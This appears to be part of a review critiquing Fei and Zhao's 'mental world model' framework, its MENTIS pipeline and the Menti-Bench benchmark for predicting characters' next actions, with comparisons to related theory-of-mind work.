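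Fei and Zhao's taxonomy has no name for this error, although it could easily change the answer in Amy's scene. If the observation left out Lisa's rule, Amy would seem free to move the bag. The abridged format in the appendix makes this omission more likely because its fields for the target's own mind cover beliefs, goals and emotions but not norms. The full format may have a field for norms. If it doesn't, the observation will include the rule only if the model records it as one of Amy's beliefs.

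Jeon and Lee recommend stating what a character doesn't know instead of deleting it. In a preliminary test, they put a phrase like "Liam does not know that" before each event a character had missed. Models did substantially better on false-belief questions and no worse on questions about true beliefs. The "Unknown" marker partly matches this advice. It indicates to later stages that Amy lacks a fact but doesn't describe what she missed, which usefully keeps the fact out of her observation. Jeon and Lee also argue that strict formats such as JSON can make the filtering worse, so the format that makes an observation easy to check may reduce accuracy.

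### Reading an option as an action

MENTIS next splits each option into two aspects, a physical carrier and a mental content. The carrier is what a person does with their body or voice, such as walking, pointing or speaking. The content is what they mean or intend by it, such as a request, a threat or an apology. An intention to comfort someone has no physical effect by itself and reaches the other person only through words, a gesture or some other carrier.

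Neither aspect determines the other. "Leave now" can be an order or a joke and sound nearly the same. Conversely, a person can comfort a friend by speaking, touching his shoulder or just sitting closer.

The framework treats the target's choice as a probability distribution over pairs of carrier and content, given her observation o. The chain rule of probability splits it into two factors:

P(carrier, content | o) = P(carrier | o) × P(content | carrier, o)

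Suppose there is a 20% chance that Alice says "leave now", and a 75% chance that she means it as an order if she says it in this situation. The probability that she gives the order is then 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. If she otherwise means it as a joke, the probability that she makes the joke is 5%.

The equation holds for any pair of variables, in either order, so it doesn't imply that Alice picks her words before she knows what she means. Fei and Zhao put the carrier first because an observer perceives the carrier and then has to infer the content from it and the context.

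MENTIS does not calculate these probabilities. For each option, the model describes the physical action (the carrier) and the mental action (the content), and lists the objects affected. In option A, the carrier is putting down the bottle and towel and speaking to Lisa, and the content is a request that also corrects her belief about the painting. In option D, the carrier is moving the bag, and the content is perhaps only an intention to get back to work.

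Misparsing the action at this stage might turn Amy's request into a reproach. The simulator would then predict that Lisa will get defensive, and A would look worse than it is. Ambiguity causes a related problem, because the format allows only one reading. If "leave now" has a 25% chance of being a joke, a model that records it as an order omits that possibility from what it passes on.

An action can also mean one thing to the person who does it and another to the person who sees it. In option D, Amy may intend no disrespect, but Lisa may well take it as disrespect. Fei and Zhao define the mental component as the "meaning or intended cognitive-social effect" of an action, but elsewhere refer to the meaning others may attribute to it. It would be cleaner to record only Amy's intention in this component and leave Lisa's interpretation to the simulation, where her beliefs and rule can affect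 it.

In the formal framework, the target proposes actions from her own observation. In the experiments, the module that represents her instead takes the six options from the benchmark and turns them into branches, which is why Fei and Zhao call it a "pseudo-agent". They use fixed options to keep the comparison controlled, so that inventing options neither helps nor hurts a system's score.

It also makes the observation matter less. In the framework, a woman who doesn't know that her mug is in the cabinet would be unlikely to propose going there, but in the experiments, "she goes to the cabinet" can be on the list of options regardless of what she knows. Because the simulator doesn't take her observation as an input, her limited view can affect the answer only through how the model interprets the options and, above all, through the evaluator.

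### Simulating the six futures

For each option, one module predicts the next physical state and another predicts the next mental state. Both start from the current joint state and the action, and the program then merges their predictions. The six branches run in parallel.

In the gold annotation for option A, Lisa clears the chair. Amy can get to her desk again, Lisa no longer believes that the painting is finished, and Amy feels relieved and returns to her work. Option D also leaves the chair clear, but the mental half of its annotation records that Amy broke Lisa's rule and damaged their relationship. A system that simulated only the physical half would have no good basis for choosing A over D.

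The model would make a physical transition error if, for example, it predicted that the bag still blocks the desk after Amy has moved it. A mental transition error is more likely to affect this record. If the model predicts that Lisa doesn't mind, D looks like the quicker of two acceptable solutions.

### Scoring the futures

The evaluator then compares the branches. For each one, it receives the present state, the target's observation, the action, the predicted next state and the question. It gives three scores between 0 and 1:

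- Mental consistency: given her beliefs and goals, would the target choose this action, and does the predicted mental state follow from it?
- Physical plausibility: is the predicted outcome materially possible?
- Social appropriateness: does the action fit the relationships, manners, customs, moral constraints, duties and task in the scene?

The evaluator can also veto a branch as unsafe or illegal. A veto sets the value of the branch to zero. Otherwise the value is a weighted sum:

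r = w₁ × mental consistency + w₂ × physical plausibility + w₃ × social appropriateness

Fei and Zhao do not give the weights, which can change which option the system chooses. Suppose option A gets 0.9 for mental consistency, 0.8 for physical plausibility (Lisa might refuse) and 0.9 for social appropriateness, while option D gets 0.5, 0.95 and 0.3. With equal weights, A wins by 0.87 to 0.58. If physical plausibility had more than about 77% of the weight and the other two scores split the rest equally, D would win. This would be an evaluator error, since the system would choose the wrong option after simulating both futures correctly.

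By default, the evaluator grades all the branches in one prompt and also ranks them from best to worst without ties. If its output doesn't fit the required format, MENTIS scores the branches one at a time. Before the main experiments, Fei and Zhao compared joint ranking with separate absolute grades on 30 records. They preferred whichever method produced fewer ties, because a mechanical rule, rather than the language model, breaks ties.

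Fei and Zhao stress that the evaluator never has to pick the best option directly from the question. This is true, but ranking six options with the question available is a similar task. The difference is that the evaluator also has a predicted future for each option.

That material includes facts the target doesn't know. The evaluator has to judge whether Amy would choose an action, which depends on her limited view, but its prompt also contains the full state. Zhang's results suggest that this is risky, at least with models that tend to leak. The version of SimToM in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* has the same weakness, because its answer prompt still contains the whole story, with an instruction to use only the filtered notes. MENTIS could avoid the problem by judging Amy's choice in a separate prompt that contains her observation but not the full state.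 Judging physical plausibility does require the full state, because a jammed drawer stays shut whether or not she knows it is jammed.

Mental consistency also combines how likely a person is to choose an action with how plausible the predicted result is. Amy may be very likely to ask Lisa to move the bag, but the action could still get a low score if the simulator predicts an absurd reaction from Lisa. Separate scores would show whether the choice or the predicted result was the problem.

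A more basic problem is that social appropriateness is an odd criterion for a prediction, because people are often rude and sometimes break the law. Fei and Zhao describe an action that fits a character's anger but violates a moral constraint or a duty of her role. If the task is to predict what an angry person will do, that action may be the right answer, but the evaluator would give it a lower score. The veto is stricter. A system that gives every illegal action a value of zero would have difficulty predicting that a driver will speed.

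Predictions should account for norms, but they can do so through the target's own mind. Amy is likely to ask first because she remembers Lisa's rule and cares what Lisa thinks, and mental consistency already covers both. A separate score for appropriateness makes more sense for a robot or an assistant that has to choose its own action. Amy's record is worded as a question about what she "should" do, which fits that use better than a forecast. The two uses happen to give the same answer in her case, since asking is both the considerate action and a likely one.

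It isn't always clear what the score measures, either. In Fei and Zhao's diagram of the pipeline, Alice is trying to keep Bob from finding a folder. In the winning option, she pretends that it may be somewhere else, and this deception gets 0.9 for social appropriateness. Ripping something up and throwing it in the trash gets 0.2. Alice seems to score well for pursuing her secret goal smoothly, which is reasonable if "appropriate" includes fitting the task but surprising if it means moral constraints.

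### The decision rule

An ordinary program makes the final choice by selecting the option with the highest value and returning its letter. If two options tie, the program takes the one that the evaluator ranked higher. If they are still tied, it compares their individual scores. As a last resort, it uses a fallback with a fixed random seed, which gives the same result every time.

The same scores therefore always lead to the same answer, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The whole system is still not deterministic, because the language model may produce a different state or different scores when it processes the same scene again. The program can't determine which version is better.

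The values also show how close the decision was. Fei and Zhao call the gap in value between the chosen option and the runner-up the decision margin, and they treat a correct answer with a margin near zero as low-confidence. In the invented example with equal weights, A beats D by 0.28. However, the margin is little help in detecting errors made before the evaluation. If the parser has missed Lisa's rule, D may win by a wide margin.

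### What the baseline cannot do

Fei and Zhao present MENTIS as a baseline rather than a finished design, and most of its limits come from its simplicity. It has no trained components of its own, so it depends entirely on how a general language model responds to a set of prompts. Rewording a prompt can change how a stage behaves, and the model may return output that doesn't fit the required format. Fei and Zhao record the version of every prompt with each run because a prompt can change unnoticed while the system keeps the same name.

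The choice among six options is a larger restriction. Amy could also paint at another table, or leave the trees until tomorrow. If the benchmark doesn't offer these actions, MENTIS cannot predict them. Fei and Zhao say that the pseudo-agent could generate its own candidates, but the experiments don't test this. That would be much harder, because if the candidates don't include the action the person actually takes, the prediction will be wrong however well the system evaluates the others.

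MENTIS also predicts only one step ahead. The gold future for option A has Lisa move the bag, but she might say that she is tired and ask Amy to wait. Amy's response would then depend on how the refusal affects her, and predicting it would require another round of observation and action. MENTIS can't predict slower effects either, because it has no memory of past events and no way to carry uncertainty forward. For example, if Amy moves the bag tonight, Lisa may say nothing but be less willing to share the room's only good chair next week.

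Finally, errors pass from stage to stage. Suppose the parser omits Lisa's rule. The observation then lacks it too, so the model interprets moving the bag as harmless tidying. The simulator predicts that Lisa won't mind, and the evaluator gives D a high score for social appropriateness. Each stage after the parser processes its input reasonably. Fei and Zhao propose that later versions let a stage report low confidence or rerun the parser on the scene. In this case, the simulator would have to detect that it lacks information about how Lisa feels when people touch her things.

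## Other ways of modeling minds

MENTIS reasons about people in ordinary words, which became practical only with large language models. Earlier researchers had to express such reasoning in mathematics. More recently, several groups have proposed systems that closely resemble MWM. How much of MWM is new depends on all of this prior work.

### Probabilities over minds

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended the POMDP to several agents in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). In their interactive POMDP, the hidden state contains the physical world and a model of every other agent, including what that agent believes and wants. The planning agent assigns a probability to each combination of physical state and models, and revises it after every observation. Their test case is a game in which two agents each face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. An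 agent can listen for growls, and it may also hear a door creak, which is evidence of what the other agent has just done.

The other agent may also be modeling the first one, so the models nest, as in "she thinks that he thinks that she thinks." Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit this nesting to a fixed depth, but the calculations still grow so quickly that exact solutions are practical only for small problems. In their approach, the modeler is a player choosing its own best move, while MWM's simulator is outside the scene and predicts what someone else will do.

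Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum took the observer's side in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). A planner starts with a goal and works out the actions. Their model starts with the actions and works back to the goal, on the assumption that people take fairly efficient routes to what they want:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A later version infers beliefs as well. In one example, a student walks past a Korean food truck to look around the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. The model infers, as people do, that he was hoping for a Mexican truck and thought it might be around the corner. The researchers tested these models against people's judgments of short animations. Fei and Zhao don't cite this work, although inferring mental states from behavior is a large part of what their state parser has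 to do.

The same rule applies to the mug. Suppose a system assigns a 50% probability to the woman believing her mug is on the table and 50% to her believing it is in the cabinet. She then turns toward the table, which she would do 90% of the time if she held the first belief and 20% if she held the second. The probability of the first belief rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. MENTIS might change its entry from "may think" to "probably thinks", but no rule determines how large the change should be.

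Probabilities can also be checked against outcomes. If a system gives many predictions an 80% chance, about 80% of them should come true. MENTIS grades each option with a number, but these numbers aren't probabilities, so all six options could score 0.9.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) updates this tradition with memo, a programming language for reasoning about minds. Its vocabulary includes "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Each memo program models one situation, and the researchers propose that the language itself is a model of an adult's theory of mind. To model how a three-year-old reasons, they describe a variant that cannot represent false beliefs.

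In one example, Zoe wants to meet Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. Ali likes good bars and dislikes walking, so the program makes the probability that he chooses a bar proportional to exp(quality − distance). Suppose there are two bars, and quality minus distance is 3 for the nearer one and 2 for the other. Ali goes to the nearer bar about 73% of the time. Zoe gains 10 points if she finds him, so she expects 7.3 points at the nearer bar and 2.7 at the other. She nearly always picks the nearer one, and they meet about 73% of the time.

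A programmer can easily make the mistake of letting Zoe's choice depend on where Ali actually is. WebPPL, a more general language for probabilistic models, runs the faulty program and predicts that the two are almost certain to meet. Memo detects the error and refuses to run the program. The error is a form of perspective leakage, which MENTIS tries to prevent with a prompt, whereas memo enforces its rule on every program.

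But the rule doesn't guarantee that the program describes the situation correctly. Someone still has to list the bars, supply the numbers and decide who knows what. For the scene with Amy's painting, they would have to list in advance everything Lisa might feel about her sports bag and how likely each reaction is. MENTIS's main advantage over these formalisms is that it can start from the story itself. A language model could write the program or supply the probabilities, but those numbers might be no more reliable than the model's use of the word "probably".

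### Networks that learn from behavior

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the behavior of artificial agents by watching them move around small grids. One part of the network summarized how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, another summarized the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, the researchers moved an object while the agent could not see it, and the network learned to predict that the agent would still head for the old location. The network had no built-in variable for belief, so it is an early example of modeling minds without MWM's explicit entries. However, agents on a grid are much easier to predict than people.

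In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about real people's goals, beliefs and next actions, using 30-second videos from cameras those people wore. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The model could also earn a bonus that depended on its accuracy with the frames in order and its accuracy with the frames shuffled. The bonus was meant to favor answers based on the sequence of actions over answers based on a single object, such as "cooking" because a knife is visible.

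Accuracy on 150 test questions rose from 54.7% to 84.7%, slightly above the human score of 83.3%. But the same training without the bonus reached 82.7%, so the bonus accounts for only three more correct answers. The bonus may add so little because, in the main version, a model can earn it while ignoring the order of the frames completely. Its accuracy on the ordered frames only has to be more than 0.8 times its accuracy on the shuffled ones. On 120 questions from another dataset, the full method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 57.5%, so most of the improvement did not carry over.

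The paper calls the result a step toward a "mental world model", but the trained model answers questions and keeps no explicit state. Its video is also filmed from the person's own viewpoint, the opposite of MWM's. A camera on the woman's head would not record someone moving the mug behind her back, so the video would not give the model information she lacks. But the model also could not predict that she will find the table empty.

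### Where the term comes from

*Embodied AI Agents*, a June 2025 paper by researchers at Meta, proposes that AI glasses, avatars and robots should learn "mental world models" of their users. The paper distinguishes glasses that coach someone through a physical task, such as cooking, from glasses that tutor someone in mathematics, and associates mental world modeling with the tutor. It uses the term a little loosely. In some places it means a model the agent learns of the user, and in others it seems to mean the user's own picture of the world.

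*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* credits the Meta paper with the formal definition and clears up this ambiguity by distinguishing a mental model, the picture of reality in a person's head, from a mental world model, an engineered representation of what is in that person's head. The review first appeared online on December 24, 2025, seven months before Fei and Zhao's paper, and used the abbreviation "MWM". Fei and Zhao cite neither the review nor the Meta paper. In October 2026, Qingshi Wang and Huiqi Tong gave their own model the same name and abbreviation without citing Fei and Zhao.

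The earlier review also contains some of the substance of Fei and Zhao's proposal. The state of its mental world model includes both physical and mental attributes. Its equations divide the state into the environment, the agents' memories and their observations, and the transition depends on what every agent does. But its formula for choosing an action takes the true state of the environment as an input, alongside memory and observation. Read literally, this would let the woman's choice depend on where the mug really is. This may be a slip, since the accompanying text mentions only memory and observations. Fei and Zhao's formula avoids the problem because the target acts only on her observation.

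### The closest precursor

*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the system most like MWM, ten months before it. Like MWM, the system starts from a version of the POMDP and adds mental states to the world state. A language model converts a story into a format called S³AP, which records the scene and each character's observations and actions at each time step. A character's private thoughts and feelings go into her observations with a special tag. When someone moves the mug, the record would show that he saw it move and that the woman observed nothing.

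They first tested whether these notes help language models answer questions about stories. Seven models took five existing theory-of-mind tests, with and without notes written by OpenAI's o3, and reasoned step by step in both conditions. The notes raised the score in 30 of the 35 pairings of model and test. The largest average gain was 11.1 percentage points, on FANToM, in which people leave a conversation and miss part of it. The smallest was 2.2 points, on a test of nested beliefs, and could be due to chance. The 51% gain that the paper highlights is the relative improvement of one model, OpenAI's o1, whose score on FANToM rose from 41.5% to 62.3%.

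The format of the notes made little difference. On 100 questions, GPT-4o scored 85% without notes, 88% with notes in JSON and 89% with the same notes as a bulleted list. It mattered more which model wrote the notes. On one test, notes by o3-mini raised o1's score from 83.5% to 94.3%, more than o1's own notes did, although o3-mini was slightly worse than o1 at answering the questions directly. MENTIS might therefore benefit from using one model to parse a scene and another to simulate what follows.

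Zhou and colleagues also used their world model to guide conversations, with a method called Foresee and Act. An agent drafts an action, and the world model predicts the next social state, including how the other person might interpret the action. The agent then revises its draft. They tested this on 100 difficult role-plays in which two characters pursue private goals and an evaluator scores the agent from 0 to 10. The method improved scores for most pairings of agent and world model, by up to 18%, but some pairings scored about the same or worse.

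Fei and Zhao acknowledge that MWM is similar to the work of Zhou and colleagues but call MWM broader. They say that Zhou and colleagues mainly offer a way to represent and reason about social situations, while MWM derives the target's view from an outside view of the whole scene and simulates the physical and mental results of each option.

Zhou and colleagues' parser writes the scene and everyone's observations together, whereas MENTIS derives the observation from the state in a separate step, so a researcher can correct the state and see whether the observation changes. MENTIS simulates six options and compares them, while Foresee and Act simulates one draft. MWM has named entries for norms, group beliefs and relationships, which S³AP can record only as free text. MENTIS also accepts pictures and video, while Zhou and colleagues' system handles only text.

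In other ways, Social World Models is broader than MENTIS. It records what every character observes, while MENTIS does so only for the target. Its format covers a whole sequence of events, and its agents hold conversations of many turns, whereas MENTIS predicts a single step. The paper tests its approach on several established benchmarks, some of which members of the team had helped to build. Like MENTIS, its Foresee and Act method predicts the mental effects of an action before the agent commits to it, so Fei and Zhao's description leaves out the part of the work that most resembles theirs. Fei and Zhao did not run Foresee and Act on Menti-Bench, so there is no direct comparison of the two systems' accuracy.

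### Following a person over time

Two later proposals address MENTIS's lack of memory. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong follow one person through a series of events. Their system also has "branches", but each branch is a way the person might interpret what has just happened, not an action she might take. If a friend walks past without a greeting, she may think that he is angry with her or that he didn't see her. The system keeps up to three interpretations, gives each a probability, and rates 40 mental factors for each. It then weights each interpretation's prediction by its probability and adds the results. Suppose she apologizes 60% of the time if she thinks he is angry and 10% of the time if she thinks he didn't see her. If the first interpretation has a probability of 70% and the second 30%, the chance of an apology is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%.

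Past events affect the result in two ways. An interpretation grows stronger each time a similar one recurs, and earlier mental states fade at a rate that depends on how important the event was. After 30 days, an event of the highest importance still has about 61% of its original weight, while one rated 0.1 out of 1 has about 3%. This gives the system an explicit rule for how mental states change, which MENTIS lacks. But the numbers are less exact than they look, because Wang and Tong don't describe fitting the rates to data on how long people's feelings last, and a language model supplies many of the scores that go into the formulas.

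The system reportedly answered 96.5% of 1,420 questions correctly on DynToM, a public test of how mental states change, compared with 84.4% for the best ordinary language model tested, Gemini-3.8-Flash. On 400 questions about conversations in which one person recommends something to another, it scored 94.0%, compared with 89.5% for Gemini. The text does not name the language model inside the system, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the architecture and how much from that model.

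An ablation on their own event sequences raises another doubt. Removing the components that represent the person's fixed views of herself and the outside world cut accuracy from 95.0% to 62.0%. Gemini achieved 73.8% with no such architecture, so part of the drop must come from breaking a pipeline that depends on those components.

*Human-Oriented World Model*, by Hou and colleagues, a different team from the one that trained the video model, is more cautious. It cites MWM and discusses what a system would need to support the same person over many meetings. In the paper's main example, an assistant watches someone practice badminton. An unsteady movement could be normal for her, a response to a harder exercise, or a sign of fatigue, and earlier sessions help the assistant tell which. If she repeatedly recovers sooner than expected when she rests, the assistant revises its model of how she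 recovers, which changes its next estimate and forecast.

The framework also separates what the assistant proposes from what the person does. Predicting how she will feel if she takes a break is different from predicting whether she will agree to take one. MENTIS doesn't need this distinction because its options are the target's own actions, but an assistant built on MWM would. The proposal also specifies useful comparisons for future experiments, such as testing whether knowing how a person changes over time improves predictions beyond knowing her usual level.

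### What MWM adds

The table compares the approaches on the points that matter most for judging what is new.

| Approach | What the state contains | Viewpoint | Simulates change? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP | Physical state and models of other agents | A participant | Yes, with probabilities | A two-agent game |
| Inverse planning | Goals and, later, beliefs | An outside observer | Predicts actions with a planner | People's judgments of animations |
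| Machine Theory of Mind | Learned summaries without named entries | An outside observer | Predicts behavior only | Artificial agents on grids |
| Memo, by Chandra and colleagues | Whatever the program defines | Any agent in the program | Yes, choices and changes of belief | Worked examples |
| *Embodied AI Agents* | The user's mental state | An assistant | Proposed | A research program |
| *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* | Environment, memories and observations | Each agent | In equations | A literature review |
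| Training on first-person video | No explicit state | The camera wearer | No | 270 questions about videos |
| Social World Models, by Zhou and colleagues | Scene, observations, actions and private thoughts | Every character | One step, for one draft action | Five story tests and role-plays |
| MWM, by Fei and Zhao | Physical and mental halves | Outside, plus the target's view | One step, for each option | Menti-Bench |
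| *Beyond Large Language Models* | Interpretations and 40 mental factors | One person | Across events | Two public tests and its own scenarios |
| Human-Oriented World Model | The person, surroundings and relationships | An outside assistant | Across meetings, in theory | Not yet tested |

The name, the joint state, the partial view and the simulation of mental effects all have precedents. Fei and Zhao's theoretical contribution is mostly in how they combine these parts, with an outside simulator, a target who acts on her own view, and separate predictions for the two halves of the state. They also divide an action into a physical carrier and a mental content, which goes beyond the earlier proposals, where "cognitive actions" are separate acts such as recalling a memory. J. L. Austin had already drawn a similar distinction in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), between the words a person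 utters and what she does by uttering them, such as promising or warning.

Fei and Zhao's more distinctive contribution is their experimental method. They recorded the gold starting state and observation, along with a gold next state for every option in every scene, 2,688 next states in all. They can therefore replace one stage's output with the gold version, rerun the later stages and measure how much the score improves. They can also test the prediction of what happens next, which a question about a character's present belief does not require. Zhou and colleagues instead diagnosed their system's failures by examining 64 wrong answers, and attributed about 80% to the notes and 8% to the reasoning that followed.

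## Menti-Bench and what its scores measure

A system can do well on many tests of social reasoning by picking up surface cues in the answers, without working out what anyone believes. Fei and Zhao built Menti-Bench to check the steps leading to an answer as well as the answer itself. The gold annotation for each of its 448 records covers the starting state, the target's observation, the six successor states (2,688 across the benchmark) and the correct option.

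Menti-Bench has 320 text stories, which average 286 words. Another 100 stories use pictures, and 28 are videos with sound. Just over half of the stories take place in homes, and the rest are set in outdoor public places, businesses, institutions and workplaces. The stories fall into four categories.

| Scene category | Records | Share | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 213 | 47.5% | Beliefs, intentions, emotions and politeness |
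| Object or resource | 126 | 28.1% | What an object is good for, who owns it and who can get at it |
| Spatial or perceptual | 58 | 12.9% | What the target can see or reach |
| Risk or norm | 51 | 11.4% | Safety, consent, privacy and duties |

At least two characters appear in 78% of the scenes, and Fei and Zhao infer that most records require reasoning about other people's minds. That may be true, but little of this reasoning is the kind the mug example requires. They report that only "a handful" of scenes depend entirely on a simple false belief, and only a few require reasoning about what one person thinks another thinks. A system could therefore get most of the false-belief scenes wrong and still score well overall. The metrics include a breakdown by depth of mental reasoning that would show such failures, but the published results omit it.

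### Making the scenes

Fei and Zhao adapted the stories from existing theory-of-mind and social-reasoning material. They cut each one just before the target acts, made the surroundings explicit, and reworded the question to ask what the target will do next. They then wrote six options that all read naturally, though an option may be physically impossible, conflict with what the target believes or intends, break a norm, or have bad social consequences.

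For the text stories, Fei and Zhao also moved the characters' thoughts out of the narration, shortened the questions to an average of 5.5 words, and revised the options twice to remove giveaways. A separate language model then tried to answer the questions without the story. Finally, people reviewed the ambiguous records and changed the answer key wherever the original answer was not the "uniquely defensible best action".

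The pictures and videos are AI-generated. Before making the pictures, Fei and Zhao checked each story for missing information, events out of order and clues to the answer. They then tested whether the pictures contained enough to solve the problem, and fixed or replaced those that didn't. Pictures can't show names, so when the answer options use them, the accompanying text identifies the characters, for example by saying that the woman in the blue coat is called Anna. Human reviewers kept only the 28 of 50 videos whose images and sound matched the intended scene. This probably favors scenes that are easy to generate, so a loud argument, for example, may pass more often than a brief glance.

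### What models can guess from the options

A system can't do well on this test just by always choosing the same letter or by judging options by their length. Each letter is the correct answer between 71 and 79 times, so always choosing E, the most common, would be right only 17.6% of the time. Correct and wrong options are also about the same length, averaging 28.4 and 26.6 words respectively.

To look for less obvious shortcuts, Fei and Zhao gave all eight language models the target, the question and the options but no story. The models averaged 31.3, compared with 16.7 for random guessing and 33.3 for ruling out three of the six options and guessing among the rest. Fei and Zhao attribute the models' advantage over random guessing to some wrong options being less plausible as next actions whatever the story. They see no exploitable pattern, because the scores stay between 29.7 and 33.2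 and a stronger model "extracts nothing more from the options alone".

That last claim is slightly too strong. Each company's models rank in the same order with and without the story, so better models do seem to extract a little more, though the whole range is only 3.5 points, or about 16 records. More importantly, the models ran at low reasoning effort in this test, compared with medium in the main experiments, and could reply only with a letter. With more time to compare the options, they might have found more clues.

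The result also doesn't show why the wrong options are implausible. Some may make no sense, and others may just be inconsiderate. Someone who hasn't read about Amy and Lisa might still guess that asking a roommate to move her bag is a better answer than moving it without asking. If models get some of their 31.3 points by choosing the most considerate option, the test partly measures knowledge of good manners. Fei and Zhao could check this by having people rate how considerate each option is and seeing how often the models choose the highest-rated one.

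### Final-action F1

The main score, final-action F1, combines two measures for each answer letter. Precision is the share of a system's answers of "A" that are correct. Recall is the share of the records with correct answer A that the system gets right. The F1 for that letter is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the final score is the average over the six letters, multiplied by 100.

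Suppose a smaller test has ten records and two options, with A correct for five records and B for the other five. The system gets all five A records right but answers A for two of the B records, so it gets eight of the ten right. For A, precision is 5/7 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.83. For B, precision is 1 and recall is 3/5, so F1 is 0.75. The average F1 is 0.79, very close to the accuracy of 0.80.

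Accuracy and F1 differ more when a system chooses one letter much more often than the others. On a six-option test with evenly distributed answers, a system that always answers A has an accuracy of 16.7% but an F1 of 4.8, because it scores zero on the other five letters. When a system's answers are more balanced, F1 can be read as roughly the percentage correct.

Neither score gives partial credit. A system that wrongly predicts Amy will move the bag scores no better than one that chooses an absurd answer. Confidence doesn't affect the scores either, so a system that narrowly prefers the right option gets the same credit as one that is certain of it.

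### What the human score shows

People who took the test under the same rules scored 98.5, or about seven mistakes in 448 records. Fei and Zhao don't say how many people took part, how many records each person answered, or whether any of them had helped make the test. They also don't say whether 98.5 is an average of individual scores or the result of a vote.

This last detail could considerably change the comparison with the models. If three people were each right 93% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right 98.6% of the time. The best MENTIS score, 90.7, would then be about two points below a typical person rather than eight.

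The human score shows that the stories contain enough information for people to find the intended answers, and that the answer key doesn't just reflect its writer's quirks. Fei and Zhao conclude that the task is "nearly unambiguous". But people agree with the key partly because reviewers had already revised ambiguous records to leave one defensible answer, and real situations don't go through such a review.

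The score is harder to interpret as a measure of how well people predict each other. Amy is fictional, so no one can check what she did next, and the human score measures only agreement with the answer key. People can agree about a scenario and still be wrong about real behavior. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health programs, human raters predicted how people described in scenarios would behave. Language models did about as well as the raters, but both sets of predictions differed from what real participants did. The paper attributes the remaining error to a gap between "envisioning and actually doing" something. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the people in the scenarios.

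### Likely actions and appropriate actions

It is also unclear whether the right answer is the most likely action, the most effective one or the most considerate one, which are often but not always the same. Fei and Zhao describe the task as selecting the target's "most likely next action", but their two printed example questions, about Amy's painting and Alice's folder, ask what the character "should" do. The reviewers looked for the best action. In Alice's case, "best" seems to mean the most effective way to reach her goal, since she succeeds by deceiving Bob. In Amy's case, it could equally mean the most considerate.

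Suppose Ben is in a meeting where a coworker, Tom, presents Dana's chart as his own. Ben could speak to Tom afterwards, complain about him to a friend at lunch, or do nothing. Many people would say that he should speak to Tom. But suppose that of 100 people in Ben's position, 30 would speak to Tom, 25 would complain to a friend and 45 would do nothing. A test that counts the best action as the correct answer would give full marks to a system that predicts Ben will speak to Tom and no marks to one that predicts he will do nothing, even though the first prediction would be right for 30 of the 100 people and the second for 45.

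These numbers are invented, but people do distinguish between the two questions. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) asked 871 people to judge both what an observer would do and what the observer should do in 450 everyday violations of social norms. Participants expected gossip but didn't endorse it. They also often expected inaction. "Do nothing" made up 38% of the responses for coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends, and 60% for strangers, while direct confrontation made up only 12.5% and 8%, respectively.

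The six language models in the study, which date from 2025, were more punitive than people, predicting gossip and confrontation where people expected no reaction. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models shifted from gossip toward confrontation, while people preferred restraint in both cases. Rai and colleagues measured what people expect rather than what they do, so even the "would" answers may not match real behavior. But their design would suit Menti-Bench well. If several people answered both questions for every record, Fei and Zhao could report separate scores for the scenes where the answers differ.

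Some evidence suggests that the two coincide in Menti-Bench. If the people who scored 98.5 followed the instruction to choose the most likely action, they considered the gold answer the most likely of the six in almost every scene. But the word "should" in the questions may have influenced them, and the most likely of six options could still be something only a minority of people would do.

Menti-Bench measures whether a system picks the action that the benchmark's makers, and apparently most readers, consider right for a fictional character. This requires social understanding, but the scores are only indirect evidence about how well a system forecasts what real people do, and therefore about whether explicit mental modeling is necessary for predicting human decisions.

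### Tests based on people's real choices

Other researchers have scored language models on decisions people actually made, and their results suggest that the difference matters. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models before and after alignment, the additional training that teaches a model to give responses people approve of. The study used 120 pairs of models and 10,050 decisions from multi-round games in which people bargained, negotiated, decided whether to trust a seller, or chose whether to cooperate. The original model predicted people's choices better in 213 comparisons, and the aligned version did so in 22. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't remove this advantage.

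The aligned models did better in simpler settings. They won about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They were also ahead in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment pushes a model toward the behavior people endorse, which helps when people behave close to that standard but hurts once they start to retaliate or return favors.

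Fei and Zhao's eight models have all had this kind of training. Menti-Bench requires a single action, so it resembles the settings where aligned models predict people well. The resemblance is not exact, because some of its stories include a history between the characters, such as Lisa's rule about her bag. But the answer key favors defensible actions, so an aligned model's bias would probably help it on this test, even in a scene where a real person would be more likely to retaliate.

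A one-step test can also miss errors that develop later. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports on a public-goods game, in which players repeatedly decide how much of their own money to put into a shared fund. Eight of 11 language models contributed amounts within a preset margin of human behavior in the first round, but none did by the last round. People tend to contribute less as the game goes on, but only one model followed this pattern. The models were playing the game rather than predicting other players, so this problem is related but not quite the same.

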